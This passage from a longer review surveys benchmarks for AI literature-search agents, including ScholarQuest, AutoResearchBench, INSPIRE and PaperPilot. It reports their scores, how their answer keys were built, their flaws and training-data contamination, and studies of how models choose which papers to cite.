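| Setting | "Which papers study or evaluate privacy and security issues [...] in the healthcare domain?" | 19 | 0.226 | 0.341 |
| Comparison | "Which papers report that transfer learning outperforms random initialization in model performance?" | 15 | 0.250 | 0.327 |
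| Scope | "papers on software maintenance tools that exclude static analysis tools from their scope" | 12 | 0.091 | 0.182 |

One-shot search here means sending a single query to an engine that matches by both keywords and similarity in meaning. PaperScout, the two-tool agent described earlier, has the same first author as the test.

The researchers sampled from 1,631 topics in a standard classification of computing and had a language model write one query of each kind per sampled topic. About two-thirds of the 39,888 queries were exact duplicates. After further filtering, which included requiring each query to have 5 to 200 correct papers, the test covered 373 topics.

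Candidate papers for the answer key came from searching Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar with ten rewordings of each query and following citations for up to two steps. Several models then scored each paper from 0 to 2 based on its title and abstract, and only papers that scored 2 entered the key. Three experts rechecked 450 of these scores, 150 at each level. They agreed with 129 of the 2s, and would have raised 12 of the 1s and one of the 0s to a 2. So about one in seven papers in the key doesn't strictly meet the criterion, but an agent must still return those papers to achieve perfect recall.

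Ten of the scope query's 12 correct papers have titles about fixing code, but software maintenance also includes refactoring old programs and moving them to new platforms. Abstracts rarely list what a tool leaves out. An agent could therefore return many papers that fit the condition and still score badly, so some of the low recall on scope queries may be due to the answer key.

*AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses much tighter criteria. In its 600 "Deep" questions, the agent must identify one particular paper or, in a tenth of cases, report that no such paper exists. Annotators chose papers with roughly 10 to 100 citations, read them in full and collected minor details, such as a secondary choice of method, a step in a proof or an author's affiliation. They avoided dataset names and main claims, and reworded the details so that a keyword search wouldn't find them. They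 then removed every clue not needed to identify the paper. For the questions without an answer, they changed one core clue so that no paper fitted.

The other 400 questions ("Wide") ask for every paper that meets a set of conditions, on average nine papers. A new candidate entered the answer key only if three models all accepted it, and human experts then checked the final sets. The score is intersection over union, the number of correct papers returned divided by the number of distinct papers in the answer and the key combined. If the key has nine papers and an agent returns twelve, six of them correct, the score is 6/15, or 0.4. Padding the end of a list with irrelevant papers lowers this score but not nDCG.

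### Finding one paper and finding them all

Bragg and colleagues include two search tests in *AstaBench*. PaperFindingBench has 267 test queries in computer science. LitQA2-FullText-Search has 75 in biology and is scored by recall@30, which counts a correct paper only if it appears among the first 30 results. The suite's standard search tools give all agents the same collection of papers and exclude those published after a cutoff date, so later publications can't change the right answers.

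Asta Paper Finder, a system built for this task, scored 39.7% on the computer-science test and 90.7% on the biology test. GPT-5 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls scored 26.4% and 82.7%. The difference in biology is six questions, and the margins of error overlap. Paper Finder cost about $0.06 to run per computer-science query, and GPT-5 cost about $0.43. These results are from 2025, when GPT-5 was new, so they are a poor guide to current models.

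A high score for finding a specific paper doesn't carry over to collecting a complete set, even in biology. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a trial in which seven deep research agents, systems that search at length and write a report, looked for pre-2005 articles with calcium-binding data on cardiac troponin C, a heart-muscle protein. The criterion was clear, but the best agent missed about half of the references experts had collected. Another agent, Qwen3.7-Plus, cited 60 distinct papers over its runs, and 27 of them didn't exist.

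Recall on *ScholarQuest* also falls as the number of correct papers grows. Counting everything it returned, PaperScout found 40.5% of the correct papers when there were 5 to 25 of them and 27.8% when there were 151 to 200. Scope queries are also difficult, because agents often search for the term the query excludes. When asked for papers on remote replication of data but not local replication, none of the three specialised agents in the comparison found any of the eight correct papers.

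General models do better than these small specialised ones, at least on a subset of 100 queries whose keys researchers had corrected by hand. Each model used the same two tools, search and citation-following, for up to 15 rounds:

| Model | Tool calls | Papers seen | Recall, all results | Recall, first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3 | 1,095 | 0.648 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 419 | 0.415 | 0.296 |
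| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3 | 645 | 0.395 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 38.6 | 629 | 0.361 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.6 | 463 | 0.357 | 0.239 |
| PaperScout (4 billion parameters) | 45.8 | 418 | 0.291 | 0.204 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 319 | 0.280 | 0.215 |

GPT-5.6 Sol found far more papers than Gemini, but most of its lead disappears if only the first 50 results count. For someone who wants ten papers to read, the gap between the two is smaller than the gap in total recall. The results also depend on more than the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol had its own prompt for keyword search, a shared program ranked the papers for every model, and the averages leave out queries on which a run failed. GPT-5.6 Sol found 81.7% of the correct papers for setting queries but only 40.5% for scope queries.

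### Seeing a paper without opening it

In the results Xiong, Luo and colleagues published in April 2026, no model reached 10% on either kind of question. Claude Opus 4.6 led on Deep questions with 9.39%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on Wide ones with 9.31%. On BrowseComp, a test of general web browsing, scores can exceed 80%. Longer searches didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 answered 7.44% of the Deep questions correctly in about six turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 managed 4.2% in nearly 29. On Wide questions, GPT-5.4 stopped too early, after fewer than four turns on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 searched for 27 turns but returned too many papers that failed one of the conditions.

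Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, looked for where Deep searches go wrong. They ran a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the 540 questions that have an answer. The agent got 17.8% right when told to use the whole question as its search query, and 24.6% when it wrote short keyword queries instead. These figures aren't comparable with the April ones, because Li and Zhao left out the questions without an answer. They also added the full text of every target paper to a search collection that held full text for only 7,703 papers, which made the targets easier to find.

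For each question, they recorded whether the target appeared in the search results and whether the agent then tried to search inside it. Keyword queries brought up the target for 476 questions, and whole-question queries for 207. But the agent tried to search inside the target for only 191 of those 476. Their counts imply that it answered 125 of these 191 questions correctly (65%), but only 8 of the other 349 questions in the test. Part of that difference must come from the agent opening papers it already thought were right.

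Exposure was good, but selection was poor. Position in the list doesn't fully explain the poor selection, since the agent never opened 47% of the targets that first appeared in the top five. The wording of the questions probably contributed. The annotators had removed any detail that a title or abstract would give away, so the agent had few clues about which papers to open, and skipping the right one may have been a reasonable guess.

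Li and Zhao also tested a "read-first" rule, which required the agent to look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27.4% more attempts to read inside papers, but it reached the target on only 199 questions, up from 191. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, with 60 newly correct answers and 60 newly wrong ones. Most of the extra reading went to the wrong papers, so the agent still needed a way to tell which papers to read closely.

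### Asking the user

An assistant that is unsure what counts as relevant can also ask the user. A request for follow-up work on a paper, for example, could mean direct citations, recent extensions or work that builds on one component. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) tests whether asking helps. Its agent, PaperPilot, receives a starting paper and a request for one of five kinds of related work: predecessors, successors, siblings, benchmarks or surveys. It can ask questions before it searches. It writes out its search as a series of steps, such as "follow citations" or "filter by date", and can edit them after feedback.

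Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, plays the user. It can see details of the 6 to 15 correct papers, and the researchers used instructions, text matching and a separate model to stop it from giving them away. The table shows how often at least one correct paper appeared in the first five results, followed by nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model and tools | Without asking | With asking |
|---|---|---|
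| GPT-5.4, web search | 72.5 / 33.5 | 79.0 / 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4, web search and PaperPilot's tools | 79.5 / 37.1 | 84.0 / 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, PaperPilot's tools | 69.0 / 31.2 | 58.0 / 26.8 |
| PaperPilot-9B (Qwen3.5-9B after training) | not reported | 77.0 / 32.5 |

Asking helped GPT-5.4 but hurt the small untrained model, which had trouble turning the replies into a working search. The share of its searches that failed to run rose from 2% to 9.5%, and training eliminated these failures. The headline result is that training raised the first score from 58.0 to 77.0 when the model asked. But the untrained model scored 69.0 without asking, so training and asking together added 8 points to the first score and only 1.3 to nDCG@10.

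Real users were happier with PaperPilot than one would expect from these numbers. In a human study with five sessions per participant, they found 74.7% of its papers satisfactory, against 32.0% for GPT-5.4 and 8.0% for OpenAI's deep research system, which had no chance to ask them questions. *WisPaper* (2025) describes a search engine that instead turns the request into search queries and a checklist of conditions, and shows both to the user to edit. Users may find it easier to correct a misunderstanding they can see than to answer abstract questions about their needs.

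Both approaches need a user who knows what they are looking for. The simulated user had the correct papers, so it could state a criterion. With an open brief, the user can rule out a dataset they have already tried or mention how much computing power they have, but usually can't describe the papers that will turn out to matter.

### Taking information out of the query

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested in October 2026 what happens when the user leaves part of the criterion out. To see what people omit, they had three junior researchers use a deep research agent for two weeks and rephrase any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information that was missing from the first. They grouped the missing information into three types and removed each from questions in existing tests:

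- Scope, meaning limits such as a period, place or population. A question about home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic loses the pandemic.
- Terminology. "Non-aspirin NSAIDs" becomes "pain relievers".
- Preferences, such as a request for a detailed comparison of strengths and weaknesses.

A fourth version removed everything that applied. The questions came from ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench, which all ask for long written answers. The agents were DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer against what the complete question had asked for. The table compares the complete question with the version that had lost everything, and shows how the agents responded to the latter:

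| Test | Agent | Score, complete | Score, reduced | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.377 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
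| | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.207 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.214 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.259 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Some loss in score was unavoidable, because no reader could recover the original question from some of the reduced versions. Removing only the scope or only the terminology also lowered scores in most cases, while removing preferences had less effect. More importantly, the agents rarely pointed out that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often. That was sensible, but it may account for part of GPT-5.4's loss, because an answer that only asks a question can't cover much of what the grader looks for.

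Wen and colleagues also measured query drift, defined as one minus the similarity in meaning between an agent's first and last search queries. Drift rose for all three agents when everything was removed, but it rose significantly only for DR Tulu when just the scope or terminology was removed. The agents jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their queries less. More of their search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved, which suggests that they were filling the gap with what they had learned in training. They also found more new documents but used them no more in choosing later search terms, and DR Tulu and Tongyi used them less.

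This did not show in the citations. Citation precision, here the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. The share of retrieved documents that the answer cited rose by 2.9 percentage points for DR Tulu and hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Tongyi's answers have no explicit citations. A user who checked the references would find them about as sound as before, even if they supported an answer to a different question.

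One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Agents may therefore broaden a vague question or move to a neighbouring one, as well as silently narrowing it. Sometimes they infer the missing details well. When a question about sodium hydroxide and zeolite became one about "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed the right substances and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

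Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four versions, answers with a stated assumption lost more than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would make the questions where they notice one harder to begin with. A stated assumption still lets the user see what to correct.

### What a high score is evidence of

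A good result on these tests shows that an assistant can turn a stated condition into queries, recognise papers that meet it and, where the score penalises extras, leave out the rest. It doesn't show that the assistant would have thought of the condition itself. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters in practice, since removing a single detail often led agents to look for something else.

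A low score is harder to interpret. Poor recall on method queries is a bad sign for open briefs, because an assistant that can't find papers on a named technique will struggle when it also has to think of the technique. Failing a Deep question is a weaker sign, because few projects depend on recognising a paper from a step in one of its proofs. Missing one paper is also less serious in an open brief, which usually has several useful ones.

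These tests are easier to repeat and control than open briefs. With a fixed collection and answer key, another team can repeat a run and get nearly the same result. Over three runs of *ScholarQuest*, the specialised agents' average recall had a standard deviation of about 0.005 or less. Evaluators can also vary one source of difficulty at a time, such as the kind of condition or the number of answers. Repeat runs are cheap too, as a PaperPilot-9B search costs about two cents in computing. By contrast, Ding and colleagues hide the criterion, so they have to rely on later citations, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

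An evaluator could also combine the two kinds of test by giving an assistant an open brief, then giving a fresh copy of it the same brief with the relevance criterion written out. Both copies would have the same tools, budget and answer key. If the second copy does much better, the first probably misjudged what to look for. If both do badly, the problem is more likely in how they search and check.

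## Tests scored by what researchers went on to cite

INSPIRE, which Ding and colleagues released in September 2026, takes its open briefs from problems that researchers have since solved. The correct answers are antecedents, earlier papers that a later paper built on. The test measures how many antecedents an assistant finds when it is given only the problem.

### How INSPIRE turns a published paper into a test

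Ding and colleagues start from the later paper, which they call the target. They looked for targets across the subfields of computer science, gave priority to papers with many citations and left out surveys. The test has 476 targets from 2025 and 2026, and another 1,549 from 2023 and 2024 are for training.

Each target has a cutoff three months before its first public version. The agent's search tool returns only papers from before the cutoff, so the agent can't find the target, rival papers from the same months or later work that discusses them. References newer than the cutoff don't count as correct answers.

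Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then grade the remaining references by how much the target depended on them. The top grade is for a paper whose method the target directly builds on, the middle grade for one that supplied a key concept or tool, and the lowest for background and comparisons. Incidental references drop out, as do those more than four years older than the target. The models are instructed to mark down famous papers, because any keyword search would find them. Each answer key holds at most ten papers, and at least half of the targets have ten. Of the 3,574 antecedents in the test, 5% have the top grade, 35% the middle one and 60% the lowest.

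Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the brief from the target's title and abstract. The brief covers the motivation, the shortcomings of earlier approaches and the properties a solution should have, but leaves out the method and the results. It is about 180 words long and ends with a question about what prior work to read. A model without search tools then tries to identify the target from the brief, and the main results use only briefs that passed this check.

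Some briefs still contain clues to the solution. One brief from the development set was about a camera that records many wavelengths in a single shot. The checking model couldn't name the target, but it inferred that the solution probably used Mamba, a type of neural network for processing sequences. An agent that infers the same can search for Mamba papers straight away, so the brief is no longer fully open for that agent.

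The agent reads the brief, searches, and submits a ranked list of up to ten papers, which nDCG@10 compares with the best possible list. The three grades have gains of 7, 3 and 1, so one central paper can count for more than many background papers. Suppose a key has one paper of the top grade, two of the middle grade and seven of the lowest, all of which supplied ideas. An agent that finds only the top paper and puts it first scores 0.55, while one that fills its first seven places with the background papers and misses the other three scores 0.28.

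### Results on 476 targets

Ding and colleagues gave six models the same briefs, search tool and budget. In the table, the exposed score is the best possible with the papers a model saw, and the selected score is the best possible with the papers it kept. Each of the last three columns includes only targets with enough antecedents to reach that column's number.

| Model | Tool calls | Exposed | Selected | Final nDCG@10 | Found 1 or more | Found 3 or more | Found 5 or more |
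|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.1 | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.284 | 72.3% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.7 | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 60.3% | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3 | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 55.9% | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.7 | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 52.1% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9 | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 40.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21.0 | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 35.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% |

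The best models usually find some of the relevant literature, but they rarely find the set of papers that the later researchers drew on. Claude Opus 5 found at least one of these antecedents for 72.3% of targets, but among targets with at least five, it found five or more for only 6.7%. Some of the antecedents it missed matter little, since most antecedents are background.

Extra searches did not make up for poor search quality. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the most calls, 34.7 per target, and scored 0.151, while Claude Opus 5 made 21.1 and scored nearly twice as high.

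Most of the loss came from antecedents that never appeared in the search results. For Claude Opus 5, these accounted for 0.520 of the possible score. It lost another 0.094 by leaving out antecedents it had seen and 0.102 by ordering its list badly. Its searches returned no antecedents on 17.4% of targets. On about another 10%, they returned at least one, but it submitted none of them.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show why it helps to score the stages separately. Their searches found sources of almost equal value (0.323 and 0.326), but Sonnet kept 83% of that value when selecting sources, while Sol kept 71%. Both then lost about 30% of the remaining value by ordering the sources poorly. Nearly all of the difference between their final scores therefore came from selection, a weakness in Sol that a better search engine alone wouldn't fix.

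All six models preserved between 68% and 74% of the selected value when they ordered their lists, but a random order also preserves a lot. In a shuffled list of ten papers, a single antecedent would keep 45% of its value on average, and three equally valuable ones would keep 64%. The models' ordering therefore seems to have been only modestly better than a random one.

Useful papers also kept turning up late in the models' searches. The second half was less productive than the first, as foraging theory would predict, but stopping at the midpoint would have missed roughly 26% to 36% of the total value.

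### Training on successful searches

To test whether a model can learn to do better, Ding and colleagues used the earlier targets to produce examples of good searches. A teacher model, GPT-5.5, saw each brief and the titles and abstracts of up to 12 of the target's antecedents. For each target, it wrote four searches meant to find those papers through ordinary queries. The researchers replayed every search with the normal tool and discarded any that copied the private text or submitted a paper the tool hadn't returned. They kept the best remaining search for each target if it scored high enough, then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to imitate these searches without seeing the titles and abstracts given to the teacher.

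The trained model scored 0.166 on the 476 test targets, up from 0.082 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.055 to 0.115, but it doesn't cover variation between training runs because there was only one. Exposure improved most. The share of targets for which the model's searches returned no antecedent fell from 56.1% to 29.4%. The trained model typically saw as much value within the first third of a search as the untrained model saw in the whole search. It also kept more of what it saw.

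The model may have learned to work out what a problem requires. It may also have learned which kinds of paper the graders favour, such as recent specialised papers over famous ones. Either would raise the score, but the second would be of little use to a researcher. An evaluator could distinguish between these by scoring the trained model against researchers' own labels, like those Kim and colleagues collected.

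### What other tests reveal

INSPIRE shows the AI only the problem. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead shows it who will write the future paper, along with the earlier scientific record. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) shows it only what one researcher has published so far. *MIR* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal's problem and motivation but hides its method, and *HyBIRD* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the most: a research question, a summary of existing methods and a short list of papers that contains the right ones. IdeaTaste, the test of research taste mentioned earlier, also uses later papers.

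| Test | Given to the system | Papers to rank | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | The problem | Whatever its own searches find | nDCG@10 of 0.284 |
| Ajith and colleagues | The future authors and the earlier record | Earlier papers from a collection of 502,000 | nDCG@1000 of 0.15 |
| Pandey and colleagues | One researcher's publications | 2.33 million papers | A newly cited paper in the first 100 for 30–37% of cases |
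| Garikaparthi and colleagues | The problem and motivation | A fixed collection | Mean average precision up 7.8 points on strong baselines |
| Yang and colleagues | The problem and motivation | The same collection | Mean average precision of 59.0, against 58.1 without their method |
| Liu and colleagues | The question and existing methods | 75 papers | GPT-4o's top three held 45.7% of the correct papers |

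These scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and measures differ. Mean average precision, for example, averages the precision at the position of each correct paper in a list, first within a query and then across queries.

A system that knows who the authors are can score points without any judgment about the problem. Ajith and colleagues treat the references most central to each future paper, about three on average, as the correct answers. Ranking papers by how often the authors had cited them before scored 0.10, and the best simple method, which compares papers by meaning, scored 0.13. A GPT-5 agent that could search for papers, follow citations and look up author histories scored 0.15 on a sample of 500 cases. A ranking program that another agent designed and tested over 12 hours did no better. Predicting what a team will cite is a reasonable goal in itself, but ranking papers by the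 team's past citations is enough to get two-thirds of the best score.

Pandey and colleagues deal with this by focusing on works the researcher had never cited. One of their standard methods placed at least one correct paper in its first 100 in 37.4% of cases when every reference counted, and in 32.3% when only new ones did. They also tried adding information about the researcher's next paper. Adding its title raised the figure for new references by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on how they defined a correct paper, and adding its abstract raised it by another 10 to 12. Information about a project clearly helps, but an abstract usually reveals the solution as well as the problem, so a brief like INSPIRE's should help less.

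MIR is closer to an open brief because it hides the method. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a proposal for compressing language models. A search may return papers on compressing sentences because they share the word "compressing", when the useful papers are about training a small model to imitate a large one. To help a retriever recognise such links, Garikaparthi and colleagues trained it on a graph showing which papers had taken methods from which others. Re-ranking the results with a language model raised mean average precision by a further 4.8 points.

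Yang and colleagues then added a scoring method based on hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies of general and specific ideas. Recall rose from 64.9% to 67.6% for the top five papers but fell from 61.0% to 59.7% for the top three. The test had only 139 proposals, so differences this small are weak evidence of progress. In both studies the system ranks papers for a given query, so neither study measures how an agent revises its queries or decides when to stop searching.

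ResearchBench removes the search step. For each of 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, Liu and colleagues mixed the two or three papers that had inspired it with 25 closely related papers, 25 from the same discipline and 25 from other disciplines. A model narrowed the list to 15 and then to three. GPT-4o's final three included 45.7% of the correct papers, compared with 4% for three picked at random from the full list. But the models hardly ever picked any of the 50 distant papers, so a fairer baseline is three random picks from only the correct and closely related papers, which would include about 11% of the correct ones.

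The prompt also gives the model part of a criterion by telling it that a good inspiration probably won't resemble the research question. Even so, when Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures, they attributed 56 to judging by overlap in titles or abstracts and 23 to missing a paper from another discipline that used different terms. *TCA-SIR* (2026), a later study of the same retrieval problem, similarly argues that searching by shared words or within one field often misses the inspirations that matter. Performance also varied by discipline. GPT-4o found 75.3% of the correct papers in energy science and 35.4% in physics.

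These results and INSPIRE's stage scores suggest that a model can often recognise a useful paper on a short list but has trouble getting it onto the list. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different models, fields and definitions of a correct paper.

### Are citation lists a fair answer key?

Sahu, Charlin and Pal argued in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (May 2026) that human reference lists are a poor standard. They had a model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate the relevance of each paper cited in 250 computer-science papers from June 2025 on a scale from 0 to 5. The model gave 51.4% of the 9,204 human citations a score of 3 or more, which they describe as at least moderately relevant. They also had automated systems rank candidate papers, and kept as many of each system's top-ranked papers as the human authors had cited. For the two best systems, 86.0% and 87.8% of these papers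 scored 3 or more.

If the judge is right, tests that treat every human citation as correct give systems credit for finding irrelevant papers and none for finding relevant papers the researchers overlooked. But the gap between human and system citations depends on the passing score. Another 38.2% of the human citations scored exactly 2, the grade for a paper that treats the subject as secondary. If 2 had been a passing score, about 90% of human citations would have passed, compared with at least 96% for the two best systems.

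The judge also measured something narrower than usefulness. It was given the full citing paper but only the title and abstract of the cited one, and it rated how far the two shared topics, methods and aims. It therefore gave 1 out of 5 to Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, as a reference in a paper on fine-tuning, and 0 to a tutorial on an optimisation method in a paper on reinforcement learning. A paper can take its method from work on a quite different topic, and an abstract rarely shows that connection. Sahu and colleagues accept that there are usually good reasons for such citations, and they suggest giving the judge the passages where they occur. They didn't check its ratings against human ones.

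The comparison also favoured the automated systems. They ranked candidates by comparing the same texts that the judge read, so a judge of topical fit would tend to rate their choices highly, whether or not the papers were useful. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt topical fit as a standard, because closeness to the topic didn't distinguish the useful papers from the rest.

Sahu and colleagues also report that people were 2.5 times as likely as the best systems to cite a direct collaborator (5.1% of citations against about 2%). However, they define this category as papers that share an author with the citing paper, so it measures self-citation. The difference was much smaller for papers by other people who had written with one of the citing authors, which made up 7.0% of human citations and 5.0% to 5.4% of the best systems' choices.

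Favouritism doesn't explain the low ratings. On a scale of 0 to 100, the self-citations averaged 56.1, while papers by the most distant authors averaged 50.9. Researchers often build on their own earlier work, so an accurate record of influence should include some self-citation.

The objection has less force against INSPIRE than against tests that count every reference equally. INSPIRE's graders remove incidental citations, and the four-year limit excludes older tools such as Adam. But the graders are models that infer influence from text, and a survey suggests that text is a poor guide to influence. Pandey and colleagues asked corresponding authors which works had most directly inspired their paper's central hypothesis or method, and received replies about 2,295 papers, 18% of those they asked about. Among the 313 papers with complete reference lists available, 89 of the 839 works named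 (10.6%) were missing from those lists. The true share of uncited works could be higher, because the invitation listed up to eight of the paper's references and may have steered authors towards work they had cited.

Even when a paper cited the work that inspired it, the text rarely described that influence. A classifier found a passage about building on the cited work for only 7.6% of the works that authors had named as inspirations and whose citing text was available. The share was 1.8% for other cited works, so such passages are some evidence of inspiration. Two people checked 40 of the author-named works for which the classifier had found no such passage, and they found none either. INSPIRE's graders may do better than this classifier because they also compare abstracts and sometimes read the target in full. Comparing their judgments with authors' own accounts would be the obvious way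 to check.

### One solution among several

A citation key records only one route to a solution, so an agent that takes another good route appears to fail at the exposure stage. Some of the 0.520 that Claude Opus 5 lost at that stage may therefore reflect this limit of the key. The same limit may partly explain the model's low rate of finding five or more antecedents, because a coherent reading list for one approach may share only a paper or two with a list for another.

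Evidence from MUSES suggests that which papers get cited depends heavily on who solves the problem. Pandey and colleagues replaced each researcher's publication history with those of three others who worked on similar topics, then tried to predict the same new citations. The ranking score (nDCG@1000) was 6.3 to 6.9 times as high with the researcher's own history as with the replacements. Part of this difference must come from imperfect matching, since two people in one field rarely study exactly the same thing. Still, a brief that describes only the problem omits information that helps predict which papers a particular team will use.

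INSPIRE's use of highly cited papers as targets adds a further bias. These papers tend to represent approaches that caught on, so an agent that prefers popular methods has an advantage over one that finds a sound but neglected approach. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because every model is scored against the same answers, but they still favor a model whose first guess tends to be the popular one.

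One remedy is to collect several later papers that solved the same problem and give credit for finding earlier work that any of them built on. Ding and colleagues propose that people check the answer keys for uncited influences, older foundations and alternative solutions. Having experts attempt the same briefs with the same search tool would also help. If they scored around 0.35, then 0.284 would be close to the practical limit, whereas if they scored 0.7, the agents would have much more room to improve.

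### Models that remember the later paper

A date cutoff limits what the search tool returns but not what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and INSPIRE's targets date from 2025 and 2026, so the model's training data may include many of them. A model that can recall a target can search for its references by name. Training on a target might help even if the model couldn't identify it from the brief, for instance by linking the problem to the method that solved it. Ding and colleagues say they did not control for memory or contamination. Both could affect the models' ranking as well as their scores, since more recent training data contains more of the targets.

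Later information can also leak through the search tool. For example, an old paper's current citation count may show that it became important after the cutoff. Ajith and colleagues avoid this by recording citation and publication counts as they stood when each future paper appeared.

Liu and colleagues checked for contamination by repeating their test on papers published after July 2024. No model's score changed by more than one point. This proves little for GPT-4o, because its training data ended in October 2023 and nearly all the papers in the full test were already new to it. The result is more informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose training data ran into 2024. Both did slightly better on the later papers, whereas memory would have had the opposite effect. However, a model choosing from a list of 75 has little chance to use what it remembers, while in an open search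 it can search for every title it remembers.

A more direct check for INSPIRE would compare each model's scores on targets from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff would suggest that the model had been relying on memory. Almost all of the current targets may be in the newest models' training data, so the check would need new ones. Building them is largely automatic and could be repeated every few months.

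Such a check should also separate a model's knowledge of the earlier literature from its knowledge of the target paper. A test of source selection should reward knowing the earlier literature, as a well-read researcher would, but no researcher starting on the problem could have known the target paper. Using only target papers that appeared after the model's training ended removes that knowledge and leaves most of what the model knows about earlier work.

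## Experiments on choosing from a fixed list of papers

Two assistants that search differently see different papers, so it is hard to tell from their final lists which has better judgment. If both get the same list of candidates, any difference in what they keep comes from how they choose. The experimenter can also control the information provided about each paper. One option is to hide authors, venues and citation counts so that the assistants can use only the text. Another is to change those details while keeping the text the same, to measure how much they affect the choice. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), an early example, gave four models lists of candidate references and varied the gender of the author names, so that each paper appeared sometimes under male names and sometimes under female names.

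### Eleven models and 120 papers

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that see the same papers end up citing the same few. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small neural network to imitate a larger one). Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both famous and obscure work. The models saw each paper's real title and abstract with an invented surname and a random year, but no venue or citation count.

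Each of 120 prompts showed a model 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. A model therefore saw each paper about 30 times. The limit of ten was essential because in pilot runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their choices from random ones. As a baseline, a program picked the same number of papers at random from the same sets of 30.

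With random picks, the twelve most-cited papers (the top tenth) got 15.6% of all citations. That is more than a tenth because some papers are lucky. For the eleven models, the top tenth got between 23.3% and 30.2%. Each model also ignored between 2 and 20 papers every time they appeared. The table includes a later run, described below, in which the models only had to list their choices:

| Chooser | Top tenth, writing (120 prompts) | Never cited | Top tenth, listing only (53 prompts) | Never chosen |
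|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 | 34.5% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 | 28.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 | 31.3% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 | 34.5% | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 | 31.9% | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 | 30.9% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 | 33.8% | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 | 24.0% | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 | 27.4% | 14 |
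| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 | 22.9% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 | 28.8% | 22 |
| Random picks | 15.6% | 0 | about 18% | about 1 |
| Eight experts | | | 18.9% | 2 |

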